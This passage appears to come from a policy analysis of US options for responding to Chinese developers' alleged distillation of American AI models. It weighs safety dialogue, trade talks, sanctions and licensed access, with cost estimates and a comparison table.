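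FireEye's data had gaps, but FireEye did not compete with the companies that the hackers were supposed to be helping. The best figures on distillation come from Anthropic and other developers that compete directly with the companies accused of it. Beijing would have little reason to accept their count, and the developers might not want to show their customer records to a neutral body.

The pressure before Xi's visit in September 2026 was much like that in 2015, with a threat of sanctions in July and detailed accusations two weeks before he arrived. This time no public promise followed. It is unclear whether American officials asked for one, so the outcome is weak evidence about whether such threats still work.

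### Four ways to handle it

Washington can raise distillation in either forum, punish it without negotiating, or offer Chinese companies a legal way to use American models. The table compares how each option would likely affect safety cooperation and technology denial.

| Option | Effect on cooperation | Effect on denial |
|---|---|---|
| Raise it in the safety dialogue | Takes time from testing and incidents, and invites complaints about chips | Small unless Beijing restrains its companies |
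| Raise it in trade talks | Less direct harm, but the same officials run both | Perhaps a temporary fall in fraudulent accounts |
| Punish it outside all talks | Risk of retaliation, rising with the number of companies | Some harm to the accused, but distillation continues |
| Offer licensed access for restraint | Could help if both governments allowed it | Weakens denial but makes more of the use visible |

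The safety dialogue is the worst place for a general complaint about distillation. It has had one confirmed session, and the two sides have not yet settled how the incident channel will work. Both gain from that channel, so it makes little sense to have it compete with a dispute in which one side's gain is largely the other's loss.

The theft of a dangerous model's parameters is different because criminals who stole a model like Mythos could attack either country with it, and its developer could not recall it. The incident channel would be a good way to warn of such a theft. China also has more to protect now that some of its companies keep their best models private. The two governments exempted spying from their 2015 agreement and would probably not promise to stop stealing models for their intelligence services, but they could still warn each other about thefts by criminals.

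Trade talks suit the wider complaint better. They already deal with intellectual property, and the US trade representative has made the accusation, according to Axios. American negotiators could use them to ask for action against account resellers without involving the safety experts. This would give the safety talks little protection from the dispute, because Bessent and He lead both sets of talks. Distillation would also have to compete with tariffs and rare earths, and an American president who wanted a trade deal might drop it in exchange for more soybean sales.

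The United States can punish the accused companies without Beijing's agreement. Besides the Entity List and the House bill, IAPS recommends considering sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which targets significant theft of trade secrets. It also wants Congress to stop federal agencies from using the companies' models, with exceptions for security and research. The ban would be fairly mild, since private companies could still use the models.

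Harsher penalties would be difficult to keep out of the talks in practice. China has promised countermeasures, and it has considered retaliating by limiting foreign access to Chinese models, CTV News reports. If Uren is right about the April memo, American officials will also consider the date of the next summit before they act. Punishing the resellers first would be less risky than sanctioning a national champion such as Alibaba, and would come closer to targeting the conduct that is hardest to defend.

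Licensed access is the least developed option. Washington would allow American companies to sell named Chinese customers access to certain models. The customers would prove who they were, accept limits on training, and lose access if they used hidden accounts. American companies would learn more about how Chinese developers used their models, and honest customers would no longer need proxies.

The developers accused of distillation want to train on the model's answers, so a licence that forbids this would offer them little. A licence that allows it would help them compete with the seller, and ordinary prices would not make up for that. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have taken 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. At an illustrative $20 per million tokens, they would have paid $3 million to $8 million, which is very little for material that might improve a rival's flagship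 model. Anthropic would want far more, or would refuse to sell at any price.

A licence to distil older or smaller models might be easier to agree on. IAPS notes that some AI companies already offer customers authorised distillation services. But Chinese developers with strong models of their own would gain little from distilling weaker ones, and would still be tempted to use hidden accounts to distil the best models.

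Both governments would also have to change their policies. If defensive access to the latest American models is as unpopular in Washington as Triolo thinks, access for training would be even harder to justify there. Tech Policy Press reports that China has not approved any American model for use in the country, so a Chinese company would need Beijing's permission before it could openly buy the access Washington was offering.
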